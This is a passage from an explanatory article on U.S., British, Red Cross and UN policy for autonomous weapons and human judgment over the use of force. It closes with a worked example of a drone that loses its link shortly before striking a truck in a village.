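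The Pentagon does not seem to have explained the deletion. Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. That is a plausible motive for the deletion. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw a clearer path to approval in the revision, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

### The 2026 order and the Senate bill

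The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a public revision. The memorandum also requires a yearly review.

The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct an individual drone after an enemy jams its link. If the definition applies to every weapon in flight, it would rule out attacks that continue after a link fails. If it applies to a type of weapon over its service life, engineers could satisfy it by studying failures afterward and changing the software. The second reading is more likely because the memorandum's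 stated aim is to speed up the use of AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the White House on human judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the committee's draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10. The draft would turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process into law. Weapons would have to:

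- let human operators supervise them
- include ways to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- send their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This record might show how often a tracker switches to the wrong vehicle. But impact destroys a drone's memory, so the drone would have to send its records beforehand, which it can't do over a jammed link.

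Read strictly, the rules on supervision and manual control would forbid any weapon that its operator cannot communicate with after launch, including many homing missiles. The committee is very unlikely to have intended this, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The bill would need to specify whether an operator must be able to intervene until impact or only until some earlier point.

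Much of the draft came from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also used large parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force.

The less specific House version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it rewrites the directive, but gives it more freedom. Liang was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions, and they do not seem to have become law as of early December 2026. As Liang describes them, they set no maximum response time and no limit on vehicles per operator. The draft would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

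### British policy, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy is close to American policy but describes the human role differently. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. Britain thus accepts that the human decision may come before launch and, like the United States, does not specify how long before.

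The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, calls for new binding rules in its 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems. It wants to ban systems whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and systems that target people. It would allow others only with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It suggests restricting their targets to objects that are military by nature and their use to places without civilians. It also wants humans to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

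The Red Cross rules limit time and area so that a human can exercise judgment over a specific attack. The U.S. directive also limits time and area, but only to what the commander intends. A drone permitted to hunt for targets for two hours across 2,500 square kilometers could satisfy the directive if its commander intended that. Limits that broad would not serve the Red Cross's purpose, because nobody could foresee enough about any single attack to exercise judgment over it.

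Governments have debated such rules at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Just Security reports that the UN's New Agenda for Peace set a 2026 target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that disagreement over definitions was one of the main obstacles.

The talks missed that goal, but on November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so neither country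 is likely to accept a limit on lost-link attacks soon.

### When human judgment has to happen

Horowitz holds that a human can exercise judgment by authorizing force and launching a weapon with set limits. He gives four examples, in increasing order of difficulty.

Horowitz argues that a commander authorized the force and is accountable for it in each of three examples. The first is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended U.S. Navy ships since 1980. It normally fires under direct human control, but its operator switches it to automatic when too many threats arrive at once. In the second, a pilot fires a missile that uses AI to find its target and that nobody can call back. In the third, a future uncrewed jet has orders to attack enemy bombers in a war zone and launches its missiles when it identifies a bomber.

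The fourth example is an autonomous tank, which Horowitz expects to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. The ground is less clean than the air because many civilian objects there look like a military truck, while few in the air look like a bomber.

His main argument against stricter rules is that existing weapons would not meet them. U.S. officials oppose the term "meaningful human control" because, he writes, it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not have, let alone unguided ones.

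Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Along with other campaigners, it wants meaningful human control over individual attacks. They argue that the law requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack. A commander who does not know which vehicle a drone will hit, or when and where, cannot weigh either one. If the drone then kills civilians, it may also be hard to hold the commander responsible for the software's choice of target.

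Meeting Horowitz's standard can show that somebody made a decision without showing that it was a good one. In 2003, commanders chose to leave the Patriot system in automatic mode, and a false track still led a launcher to fire on a friendly jet. Holding commanders accountable may also mean little if they could not have foreseen the mistake.

Campaigners have to specify what control over an attack includes. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the firing crew meets a requirement that people choose the target. It does not meet a further requirement that they be able to cancel the attack until the last second, and neither does any artillery shell.

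### A target approved ten minutes before the link fails

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military truck parked in a village lane. The drone needs 12 minutes to reach it. The link fails after ten minutes, so the drone flies the last two without contact with the operator.

A lot depends on what the operator did during those ten minutes. An operator with few other tasks might have watched the lane through a second drone, with current information and time to call off the attack. An overloaded one might have approved the target and turned to another vehicle without checking the lane again, so the attack would rest on information that was ten minutes old.

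Suppose that one villager enters the danger area every 50 minutes on average and stays for five. If the operator saw that the area was empty just before the link failed, there is about a 4 percent chance that someone is there when the drone strikes two minutes later. If the operator last looked when approving the attack, 12 minutes before impact, the chance is about 10 percent. That is the same as if nobody had looked, because anyone in the area at impact must have arrived within the last five minutes.

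The U.S. directive allows the drone to continue in both cases because an operator selected the truck, unless the commander set a time limit. If the commander wanted the strike within ten minutes of approval and the drone cannot meet that limit, it must end the engagement or obtain more input, and without a link it must break off. If the commander set no limit, the duty to stop or ask does not protect the villagers, but the law of war still requires the operator to consider before launch who might enter the lane.

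On Horowitz's account, the strike involves human judgment because a person chose the truck and launched the drone. But an air-to-air missile is a weak precedent for a 12-minute flight to a village, since it usually flies for a couple of minutes at most, through air with few civilians. Campaigners for control over individual attacks could accept that the operator controlled this one when approving it, but they would probably object if the operator had not looked again.

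The two sides could therefore agree on a rule for this case without settling their dispute. The rule could be that an approval expires five minutes after the operator last checked the scene. The drone could then attack if the operator had watched until the link failed, but would have to break off if the operator had looked away after approving.

If the truck that the operator approved left the lane at 40 km/h, it could be 8 kilometers away after 12 minutes. The drone might find the lane empty, search the area and discover four trucks of the same model. If its software cannot tell them apart, it has at best a one in four chance of picking the approved truck. If it attacked any of them, it would be making a new selection, which the directive does not allow a semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to do.

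Horowitz's reasoning could still permit the attack if senior officials had approved the drone as an autonomous weapon and the commander had authorized it to destroy that model of truck in that area, but his rule of thumb counts against doing this around a village. Whether British policy allowed the attack would also depend on the limits someone set beforehand. The Red Cross would keep the drone away from places with civilians, and Human Rights Watch would reject the attack because no human had judged the truck the drone was about to hit.
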